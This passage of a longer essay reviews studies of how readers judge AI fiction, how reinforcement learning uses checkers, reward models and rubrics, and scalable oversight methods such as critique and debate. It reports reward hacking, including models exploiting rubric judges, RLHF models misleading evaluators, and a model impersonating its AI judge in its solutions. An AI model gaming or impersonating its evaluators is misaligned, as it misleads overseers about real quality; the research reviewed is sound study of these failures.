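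The summaries also gave both sides the characters, the events and their order. The summary of the Ottessa Moshfegh passage, for example, included a narrator who rewatches footage of a woman leaping from a burning tower and finds her beautiful. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that turning such a summary into prose still takes originality in word choice, syntax and framing. That is true, but neither side had to invent the woman or the narrator's reaction to her. The experiment does not show whether a model can find material worth writing about or develop a voice that no earlier author had.

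All three models date from 2024, so the experts' 82.7% preference for human writing is weak evidence of how they would judge a current model given the same instructions.

### Whose taste counts

When experts and lay readers disagreed, they were often paying attention to different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked every judge for written reasons. Lay readers tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. Experts gave longer reasons, averaging 126 words to lay readers' 79, and were more likely to quote particular lines and discuss the narrator's point of view. Experts also tended to pick out the same details as each other. Two independently faulted an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much, and two others singled out the same comparison with a blue pot in an imitation of Cheryl Strayed.

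One lay reader asked of an imitation of David Foster Wallace, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long". Wallace is famous for long sentences, as anyone can check by opening his books, so they should count in the imitation's favor when readers judge which passage sounds like him. But if the reader was judging which passage is better written, they may simply dislike how Wallace wrote, and comparing the passage with his books can't show that to be a mistake.

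Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, treat such disagreements as real differences in taste. They took five earlier studies, with 101 readers and 1,471 stories, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader they trained a model to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer, and recorded which features the prediction relied on. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich language, while the second, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes of feeling.

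They use this to explain why studies of AI writing contradict each other. In one study, lay readers preferred a small language model's film synopses to those of average writers 58% of the time. In another, critics and writers preferred AI stories to stories from *The New Yorker*, a much higher standard, only 2% of the time. Since experts and lay readers mostly judged separate collections, some of the apparent difference between their tastes may come from what they read. Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoid this problem by giving both groups the same pairs, and they still found a large gap between the groups' preferences when the models had only instructions.

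Stories can also score well on one feature and badly on another. In a comparison of five-sentence stories by 60 language models and 60 people, the models' stories were stylistically complex by automated measures but tended to fall short on other measures of creativity. Readers might therefore disagree about whether the models' stories are better, depending on how much they value complexity.

There is a good argument for listening to experts, because a phrase becomes a cliché through repetition, and people who have read little may enjoy one that an editor has seen many times. If they read more, they may come to share the editor's view, as Hume would expect of a judge with practice. Chakrabarty and colleagues found some support for this. Before fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between looking machine-made and losing favour with experts, which leaves most of the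 link unexplained.

The argument is weaker when the experts have similar backgrounds. The 28 writers were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had mostly attended similar programmes, where teachers may discourage the same faults. A publisher who wants to know what will sell has little reason to prefer their opinion to that of the 516 lay readers, who are closer to the people who buy books. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) suggests "quasi-experts", who know something about a field without being professionals, as a possible compromise for researchers. Such a panel may be cheaper to assemble, but researchers who choose it are still deciding whose taste to measure.

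### Safe endings and divisive endings

An average can also hide how strongly readers feel. Suppose every reader gives one novel three stars out of five, while half give another novel five stars and half give it one. Both novels average three stars, but only the second has readers who love it.

Asano and Bastos (2026), in *How Creative is AI writing?*, found something similar in Japanese fiction. Their 58 readers, most with some background in literature or writing, read the openings of 25 stories by human authors. For each story they ranked four endings: the author's own, one ChatGPT-4 wrote from the opening alone, one it wrote from detailed instructions, and one the author and ChatGPT wrote together. An ending received 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, so a type of ending that did neither well nor badly would total about 137.5 points over the 25 stories.

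| Ending | Average score |
|---|---|
| Author and ChatGPT together | 145.0 |
| Author alone | 139.6 |
| ChatGPT with detailed instructions | 134.6 |
| ChatGPT from the opening alone | 130.7 |

The only clear gap among these differences was between the joint endings and the ones ChatGPT had written without guidance. The top three were statistically indistinguishable. Some readers gave the authors' own endings very high totals and others gave them very low ones, while the joint endings rarely got either. In the discussions afterwards, readers called the joint endings polished but not very original.

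Asano and Bastos conclude that AI mainly reduces variation and does little to raise quality. This conclusion fits the joint endings and those written from detailed instructions better than the unguided ones, which also divided readers, though mostly at the lower end. It may not hold for newer models either, since the readers took part in the summer of 2024. But the study shows why a reader or editor does not always want the story with the best average score. A magazine that publishes only stories nobody objects to will probably reject some that a few readers would have remembered for years.

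### Knowing that a machine wrote it

All the comparisons so far were blind or nearly so, but readers usually know, or think they know, who wrote a text. To measure how this affects their ratings, researchers show people the same text with different labels, so any consistent difference must come from the label. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes a series of such experiments with writing samples from ChatGPT. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these changes reliably reduced the effect.

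Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University told 1,682 people, truthfully or not, whether a story was by a person or an AI. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), the participants rated the AI's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones. They rated the AI's stories higher still if they believed a person had written them. The 6% gain and the 6.2% loss in Michigan cannot be assumed to cancel out, because the two teams used different stories and questions.

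In Down To Earth, researchers describe testing ChatGPT's stories on more than 2,000 people, with half of the stories labelled as written by an AI and half as written by a person. The results were mixed, and in three of the experiments readers generally found the human-written stories more absorbing.

Whether an AI label biases readers depends on what they are judging. If someone praises a paragraph's rhythm and withdraws the praise on learning that a machine wrote it, something other than the rhythm has changed their mind. But a widow may value an account of grief partly because she believes that another person lived through it. If she learns that nobody did, she loses one of her reasons for valuing it, but she hasn't misjudged the prose.

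Several of the MFA writers revised their standards in this way. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them a few weeks after the judging and told them which passages were by AI. One decided they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have passed over something more original. Another had always trusted that people could tell human writing from a machine's. The writers may have honestly discovered how they had judged, or they may have found explanations after an unpleasant surprise, and it is hard to tell which from an interview. The researchers had also picked examples likely to shake them. Each writer discussed ten pairs in which another judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's.

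Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that their blind test can't show whether readers would still prefer the AI passages if they knew AI had written them. They add that even readers who object to AI writing may buy an AI-written book if it is much cheaper.

### From a page to a book

A passage of 450 words is about half of one per cent of a 90,000-word novel. Chakrabarty and Dhillon chose this length partly because it isolates voice and style, which a writer has to sustain through any longer work, and partly because the models of the time could not keep a long story consistent. A judge who sees only one page can't notice that the same striking image returns in every chapter, or that a dull conversation in chapter two makes the ending work. Asano and Bastos's readers said that the short passages made them pay more attention to phrasing and scene changes than they normally would, and less to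 the overall theme.

The New York Times also used short passages, in an online quiz that drew more than 86,000 readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite it as support for their findings because readers chose the AI passage 54% of the time. But the newspaper had an AI choose the human passages and then write its own versions, and the blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that not all of the chosen passages were especially good. The large number of readers makes the 54% figure precise but doesn't correct for any weakness in the human passages.

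*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) used longer passages and found a different result. Keen readers of fiction evaluated human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts, or 25 to 30 pages. They preferred the human translations and were more likely to praise them as immersive and natural, though they could not reliably tell which translation was by AI. This suggests that differences in prose can matter over thirty pages even if readers can't identify their source. The study didn't test whether AI can construct a long story, because the original author had already done that. A direct test of the effect of length would have to compare short and long extracts from the same books.

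First impressions can also change with time. The MFA writers revisited their verdicts after a few weeks, but by then they knew which passages were by AI, so the interviews don't isolate the effect of time. Asano and Bastos spoke to seven of their readers two weeks after the experiment, with all the endings in front of them again. A better test of lasting value would be to take the texts away and ask readers a year later, still without revealing who wrote them, which ones they remember and which they would like to read again.

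## Training against a checker and training against a learned judge

Asking readers a year later which stories they remember would be a good test of lasting quality, but it would be far too slow for training a model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes coding experiments in which a model wrote 256 answers at each of up to 500 steps, or 128,000 answers in a full run. A program can test all of them. Developers could not hire enough writers to judge that many stories, so they usually train a second model to predict people's judgments or prompt an existing model to act as the judge.

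### Reinforcing the better answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works in a loop. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program checks each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, a widely used version that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, each answer gets an "advantage":

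Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the average.

Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model makes eight attempts, two of which give the right answer, 408. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward m is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of every word in the right answers and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how much any one update changes these probabilities.

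As the model improves, a right answer counts for less. Once six of the eight attempts are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.6, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.7. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. A perfect checker for proofs of a famous conjecture therefore doesn't help train a model that never proves it. Developers need questions that the model gets right sometimes but not always.

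The formula works the same way wherever the rewards come from. A program that checks only the final answer will reward an attempt that reached 408 through two mistakes that cancelled out. Lean's kernel would not reward that attempt, because it checks every step.

### Learning a score from preferences

For stories, the rewards usually start with people reading two stories written for the same prompt and choosing the better one. Developers then train a reward model to give each story a score that accounts for these choices. A common formula for this comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

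P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The scores are r(A) and r(B), and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the formula gives each story a 50% chance of being a reader's choice. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring story's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%.

Training adjusts the scores to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. If the reward model scores A one point above B and the reader chose A, the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If the reader chose B, it adds 1.31, and training pushes the scores together or reverses their order.

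The formula uses only the difference between two stories' scores to predict which one readers would choose. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change its predictions, so no particular score marks a story as good. Whether a kernel accepts a proof, by contrast, doesn't depend on any other proof.

The formula also puts every story on a single scale. Suppose a third of readers rank three stories in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. The best fit gives the stories equal scores, just as it would if readers had no preferences.

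Finally, the developer trains the writing model with the same loop, using r in place of the checker. This training can exaggerate a majority's taste. If 70% of readers prefer stories like A to stories like B, stories like A get a fitted score about 0.85 higher. A model trained only to maximise its score would write stories like A every time, and the other 30% would never get the kind they prefer. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which limits this effect.

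| Stage | With a checker | With a learned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Someone writes a checking program or supplies the answers | People compare thousands of pairs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices |
| Reward | 1 if the answer passes, 0 if it fails | The reward model's score |
| Update | Answers above the group's average become more likely | The same |
| Meaning of a high reward | The answer is correct, if the checker is sound | The reward model predicts that people would prefer this story to most others |

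### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in the economy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. The idea, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any imperfect score. A reward model may judge ordinary stories well, but training favours whatever raises the score, including writing that the reward model overrates.

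In the earlier calculation, only about one in six of the proofs that the fallible judge accepted was correct. If training makes every proof the judge accepts more likely by the same factor, the judge will eventually accept every proof the model writes, but still only about one in six will be correct. The result could easily be worse, because a phrase that gets an incorrect proof accepted for one theorem may work for all of them, while each new theorem needs a new correct proof.

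Testing the judge beforehand may not reveal the problem. Suppose one story in a thousand contains a trick that the judge badly overrates. In a test on 3,500 stories, the trick would turn up three or four times and hardly affect the judge's accuracy. But a model that writes 256 stories at each training step would use the trick about once every four steps, and each time the update would make the trick more likely.

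Programs that check code have loopholes too, and models find them. Once a developer notices one, though, they can usually tell from the specification what the program should have rejected. A reward model for stories has no specification, so the developer has to ask readers again. People are also imperfect judges, and a model trained on their approval can learn to mislead them.

### How well learned judges predict readers

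*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) is a test of story judges built from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as better. They kept only stories with at least ten votes and pairs with a clear winner. The winner also had to be the newer story, so that its lead couldn't be due to having had more time to collect votes. In 65% of the remaining pairs the winner was longer, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

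The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winning story 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Two kinds of model trained on the forum's votes reached 78%, including a fairly small Bradley-Terry reward model. When the training pairs were not balanced for length, a reward model stopped improving at 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

It is hard to say how much better than 78% a judge could do, because votes also depend on humour, timing and an author's reputation. The forum's voters also seem to have particular tastes. When Fein and colleagues fitted a simpler model to the votes, it scored stories higher for witty dialogue and characters' inner thoughts, but lower for sustained first-person narration, which *Great Expectations* uses throughout.

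There is more reason to doubt that the judge would work in training, where it would have to score stories written by a model. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their reward model picked the best and worst from each set of 64. Crowdworkers preferred its top pick to its bottom pick only 56.4% of the time. The reward model also scored between 47% and 54% on four outside tests that contain AI-written text, compared with 67% on a fifth test in which people had written both passages.

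Those five tests come from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), in which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained a judge on edits instead of votes. Professional writers had revised 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, and the researchers assumed that each revision was better than the original. To try out the judge, they had a model write 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts and used the judge to pick the best version of each. Nine experienced writers then ranked the judge's choice, a random edit and the first draft. They preferred the version with the higher score from the judge 66% of the time.

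An individual writer agreed with the judge only 55% of the time when two stories' scores differed by half a point or less on a ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. Someone choosing among a few drafts can therefore ignore small differences, but GRPO can give them as much weight as large ones, because it divides by the spread of the rewards. If a group contains two stories with scores of 6.0 and 6.1, their advantages are −1 and +1, exactly as if they had scored 2 and 9. As a model's stories become more alike, training can therefore magnify differences on which the judge is little better than chance.

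### Judges that favour AI-written text

One of the five tests pairs each human passage with an AI passage and counts the human one as better. GPT-4o chose the human passage only 7.5% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a restaurant scene by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature. A model preferred an AI version of the scene and praised its emotional depth and imagery.

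Their own trained judge had the opposite leaning. It was right on 74% of pairs across the five tests, but on almost 100% in the human-against-AI test. Pangram, an AI detector with no training in literary quality, got 100% on that test. When people had written both passages, the trained judge was right 67% of the time, no better than OpenAI's o1, which got 69% without special training. So the judge had probably learned, in part, to recognise AI prose.

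Judges newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, also favour AI text. Li and colleagues removed sections from high-quality computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models, acting as judges, preferred the AI section to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With a standard AI-written rubric, the AI section came out ahead every time.

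These figures alone don't prove that the judges were wrong, because Li and colleagues assumed that the published sections were better and did not ask readers to compare them with the models' versions. But the rubrics give some reason to think the judges were rewarding the wrong thing. The rubrics tended to list the paper's claims, methods and results and reward a section for covering them. A model could score well by covering the whole paper in its introduction, while the original authors lost points for details they had sensibly left for later.

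*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares automatic evaluations with human ones, using 100 stories by people and 100 by AI. It finds limitations in both LLM ratings and simpler measures, such as how varied a story's phrases are.

Having a judge reason before it answers doesn't reliably help. When Fein and colleagues trained a judge to write out its reasons first, its accuracy fell to 72%. Across Chakrabarty and colleagues' five tests, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored close to chance, though the later o3 reached 64%. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that explains its choices, and it agreed with professional screenwriters 68% of the time.

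Mathematicians write out their steps partly because this makes a wrong step easier to find. Writing out reasons for liking a story doesn't help in the same way, because "emotional depth" can be a reason for preferring either version of Ernaux's scene. Anyone who disagrees with a preference has to go back and read both.

### Training with a rubric

A rubric breaks one large judgement into several smaller ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which different judges should be able to check independently with the same result. This works for a criterion such as "the answer lists the side effects". A rubric for fiction has the same problem as the editor's checklist for the sentence about the two cups, because somebody still has to judge whether a character has depth.

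*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write stories by scoring them on a rubric with 16 dimensions. Stories earn points on six dimensions, up to 100 in total, for qualities such as pacing, depth of character and a distinctive voice. They lose points on the other ten, up to 151 in total, for faults such as generic language, over-explanation and predictable plots. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the rubric leaves out. A story that earned 80 points and lost 25, with no adjustment from the judge, would score 55 out of a possible 108.

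The researchers had to keep repairing this reward. Models trained on the positive dimensions began to write purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for it. Very short stories scored too well because the judge had few faults to find in them, so the researchers reduced the reward for stories shorter than requested. A story a quarter of the requested length keeps only half its reward.

They also added a published human story to each group of five attempts. The human story doesn't count towards the group's average but usually scores above it, so the update makes the model more likely to write like the human author.

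On new prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the model's average score rose from 18.5 to 52.1, compared with 68.7 for the human stories. GPT-5.4's own stories averaged 72.4, which might reflect their quality or the judge's bias toward its own style. In a small blind test, two people preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half. They still found some of the language heavy and over-insistent and some of the details contradictory, even though the rubric penalizes both.

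Improvement can also stop while the reward keeps rising. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a fixed rubric, and the reward rose almost to its maximum. But when another judge compared the model's stories with the untrained model's, they showed no consistent improvement. The researchers then trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined, as Goodhart's law would predict.

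Motwani and colleagues change the target before the model has time to exploit it. They start with one criterion and add another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria, each of the four earlier ones counts for 1/8. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares the stories in a group two at a time. A story that wins five of its seven comparisons on a criterion earns 5/7 for it.

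With this method, the model went on improving for more than 1,000 steps. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. The comparisons seem to have helped more than the changing rubric did:

| Training method | Win rate against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, each story scored alone | 57.5% |
| Changing rubric, each story scored alone | 55.7% |
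| Fixed rubric, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% |
| Changing rubric, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% |

For health advice, most of the improvement came from the changing rubric. It raised the score by 13.4% when the judge scored each answer alone and by 14.6% when the judge compared answers in pairs. Motwani and colleagues explain that many health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can check whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment without seeing another answer, but has more trouble rating the clarity of a story's plot from 0 to 1.

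The untrained model was a weak baseline because it had only 4 billion parameters. Even after training, the model beat a related untrained model with 14 billion parameters in only 28% of comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that a model can improve by judging its own stories, but it doesn't show how much a model that already writes well could improve this way.

### What the rubric score missed

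Li and colleagues tried to correct the judges' preference for AI text by looking for rubrics that favour good human writing. A model writes a rubric for the next part of a paper or story, and a judge uses it to score the human author's version and an AI version. If the AI version wins, another model revises the instructions for writing rubrics. After several revisions the human version comes out ahead, and the researchers train a writing model on the new rubrics. They can then repeat the process to find remaining faults in the trained model's writing.

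For papers, the revised rubrics gave less credit for coverage and more for economy and careful selection. The writing model, Qwen3.5-27B, still learned to exploit them. After training on the first set of rubrics, it scored 11.0 on that set, on a scale where human writing scores 10, but its score on a second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Further training on both sets reversed the drop. The model then scored 9.6 on a third set it had not trained on, up from 8.4 at the start.

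For stories, the model had to continue public-domain books from the middle of a scene. One round of training raised its score from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 6.8. The researchers, reading blind, preferred its continuations to the original model's in 19 of 20 cases. But they also measured the text with a simple program and found that its style had drifted far from the human authors'.

| Feature | Human authors | Before training | Trained on the rubrics | Trained on the rubrics and the measurements |
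|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

For the last column, the researchers made the reward also depend on how closely such features matched those of the human text. Sentences became about seven words shorter on average, and both sentence length and semicolon use returned most of the way to human levels. The overall score from the judge, which used a detailed rubric, stayed at 8.2.

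Long sentences aren't necessarily a fault, and Li and colleagues don't report asking readers to compare the two trained versions. It may have been correct for the rubric score not to reflect the difference. But someone who followed only that score would not have known to ask readers about it.

A program could measure what the rubrics missed, because sentence length can be counted directly from the text. But a model can exploit these measurements too. A story that alternated between sentences of 5 and 29 words would average 17 words per sentence, with nearly the same spread as the human authors' sentences, but it would be maddening to read.

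### Uneven progress

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems in papers that experts could hardly bear to read. Motwani and colleagues say the gap between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks has widened as developers have done more reinforcement learning on the verifiable ones.

The training signal is an obvious explanation. A developer with a sound checker can keep training without teaching the model to produce wrong proofs that look convincing. With a learned judge, more training may only teach the model to get higher scores from the judge.

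The writing experiments support this explanation, since small models improved quickly once researchers gave them a better signal. Rajendhran and colleagues' training run took about 48 hours and cost less than $500. Li and colleagues also applied their method to Wikipedia articles, but the model's score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0. They suspect that the judge was too weak to provide a good signal.

A model can also learn from good human prose without a judge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on an author's complete works was enough to reverse the experts' verdict on it. But when Rajendhran and colleagues trained their small model only to imitate the human stories, its score fell from 18.5 to −60.6, and its stories ran far over the requested length.

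The missing signal would matter less if skills that models learn on checkable tasks carried over to other work, and there are some signs that they do. OpenAI's o3, a model known for its mathematics and code, was right on 64% of Chakrabarty and colleagues' pairs, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. On Li and colleagues' story rubric, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9 and its successor Opus 5 scored 6.8, but Opus 5.5 then scored 5.9. The companies train these models on much more than mathematics and code, so these results don't show that checkable tasks alone caused any of the changes.

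Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test, though only in programming. They trained two models on coding tasks that came with full instructions and automatic tests, then tested them on problems whose requirements emerged over several messages. The smaller model's score barely changed on ordinary problems, from 36.8% to 37.1%, but rose from 23.0% to 36.7% on the conversational ones. The larger model hardly improved on either. On a separate set of repository tasks with a simulated user, its success rate fell from 34.9% to 27.1%.

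Training on conversations worked better. Li and colleagues had a simulated user reveal or change the requirements during the conversation, but still tested the final code automatically. The larger model then reached 50.6% on the conversational problems and 38.5% on the repository tasks. So a developer can sometimes add messier work to a checkable task, provided a program can still check the final result.

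A story doesn't end in an answer that a program can check. To find out whether training on mathematics makes a model better at writing fiction, researchers could train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks, leave another unchanged, and ask readers to compare their stories blind. The comparisons of o3 and the Claude models fall well short of this test.

Some of the gap may also come from how people measure progress. A proof checker registers every additional theorem, but an unreliable judge makes an improvement in writing look smaller than it is. If a new model writes the better story in 80% of pairs, and the judge picks the better story 70% of the time, the new model will win only 62% of the comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). People may therefore mistake some real gains in writing for noise.

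Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities do. The training signal probably explains much of why those capabilities are uneven. Models can still improve at writing, but the signal limits how long a developer can leave them to train unattended. In Motwani and colleagues' experiments with a single criterion, the stories started getting worse after about 100 steps, while the score for that criterion kept rising.

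## Oversight methods for work that no checker can settle

When a reward model stops tracking quality, a developer can go back and ask people to judge the work. This helps only if the people can tell good work from bad, and they may not be able to when the work is a huge change to a program or a research plan in an unfamiliar field. Scalable oversight gives the human judge AI helpers, which look for flaws, split the work into parts, or argue with each other about it. These methods all assume that judging work is easier than producing it, at least with help.

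### Whether judging is easier than doing

Jan Leike, then working on AI alignment at OpenAI, defended this assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He points out that spectators can see who is winning a football match even if they can't play, that shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build, and that employers assess their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. He also estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. Yet in an experiment at the conference, separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

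The 77% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them. Leike claims only that evaluating a paper is easier than writing one that gets into NeurIPS, not that the accepted papers are good.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in the same year that people get this intuition from an unrepresentative set of problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, a completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution. Most computer scientists believe that finding such a proof can be far harder than checking it, but this belief applies only to problems in NP, whose proofs are easy to check by definition. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually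 stops. Anyone can do this, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop.

Someone who delegates work can often avoid this difficulty by rejecting any program that doesn't obviously stop and asking for a simpler one. That fails if the author has hidden a fault in a program that looks simple. A single fault could be anywhere, so the reviewer has to check the whole program. Leike accepts this exception, warning that deliberately misleading work may be much harder to evaluate, and that if reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

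Leike's principle therefore works best when judges can send back anything unclear and nobody is trying to fool them. Wentworth's objection matters more when judges have to rule on whatever they receive. Both arguments are about work whose correctness doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. Judging a story or a joke may take little effort, but the verdict shows only how one reader responded.

### Approval that outruns correctness

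Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that models trained for people's approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), had learned to make bad work look better. Some of the models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each program. Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. In one of the reading experiments, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65%.

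Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the 2024 experiments that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the 2024 experiments are poor evidence of how much this happens in practice.

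Better evidence came from Google DeepMind in August 2026, though with an AI in place of the human judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it for solutions that a weaker model accepted. The judge didn't have the answers, but the researchers did, so they could compare approval with correctness. The judge's approval kept rising after the model's accuracy had peaked and begun to fall. The model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge in its solutions. By the time training was 30% complete, it did this in about 90% of them. The judge's reviews gradually shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

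### Critique and decomposition

The simplest form of help is critique. One model produces an answer, another points to a specific flaw in it, and the judge checks whether the flaw is real. A reviewer might need a week to find a security hole in a program but only a few minutes to confirm it once someone points to the line. Leike's essay cites an experiment in which AI critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they did unaided.

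A critic can also invent flaws, so critique helps only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. In each pair, the stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it. A second copy of that model acted as the critic, agreeing or disagreeing, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three pairs, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge stopped accepting wrong answers. In the other two, it made no measurable difference.

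The critics in the unsuccessful pairs were hardly better than the judges at recognising wrong answers. The judges in those pairs also checked much less for themselves when they had a critique, and tended to summarise the critic's view as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can easily test whether it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge keeps checking for itself. Letting the two sides reply to each other had no measurable benefit beyond that of a single critique.

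Another approach, decomposition, splits a task into parts small enough to judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this "factored cognition" when a person does the splitting. For example, someone checking whether a long report represents its sources fairly could give each of its 200 citations to a different helper, who would need to read only a page or two.

In a method called iterated amplification, models gradually take over this work. The researcher Beth Barnes explained it in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety:

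1. A developer trains a model to imitate a person doing small tasks.
2. The person takes on a larger task and passes parts of it to copies of the model.
3. The developer trains a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together.
4. The person uses the new model as a helper on a still larger task, and the process repeats.

Someone still has to combine the helpers' answers. If 198 of the 200 citations are fair and two are misleading, the report may be sound, or its main conclusion may depend on those two.

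### Debate and the classes NP and PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other before a human judge. The systems take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the judge doesn't have to look at every part of the work.

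They explain the method's potential with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. The judge corresponds to a computer that works in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, such as the square. If this judge reads one answer with a short proof, called a certificate, it can confirm answers to problems in NP. If it instead watches a debate between two perfect players, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP.

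A board game shows where debate's extra power comes from. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 20 moves per player, with ten options on every turn. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to play the 40 turns. One winning game wouldn't prove that White can, because Black might have played differently, and a list of White's replies to everything Black could do would be far too long to read. In a debate, Alice claims that White can win and plays White, while Bob plays Black. The judge only has to check that the 40 moves are legal and see who won. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when her claim is true.

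Real debaters don't play perfectly, and a winning strategy is useful only if training can find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cautions against concluding from the theorem that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that research should focus on learning.

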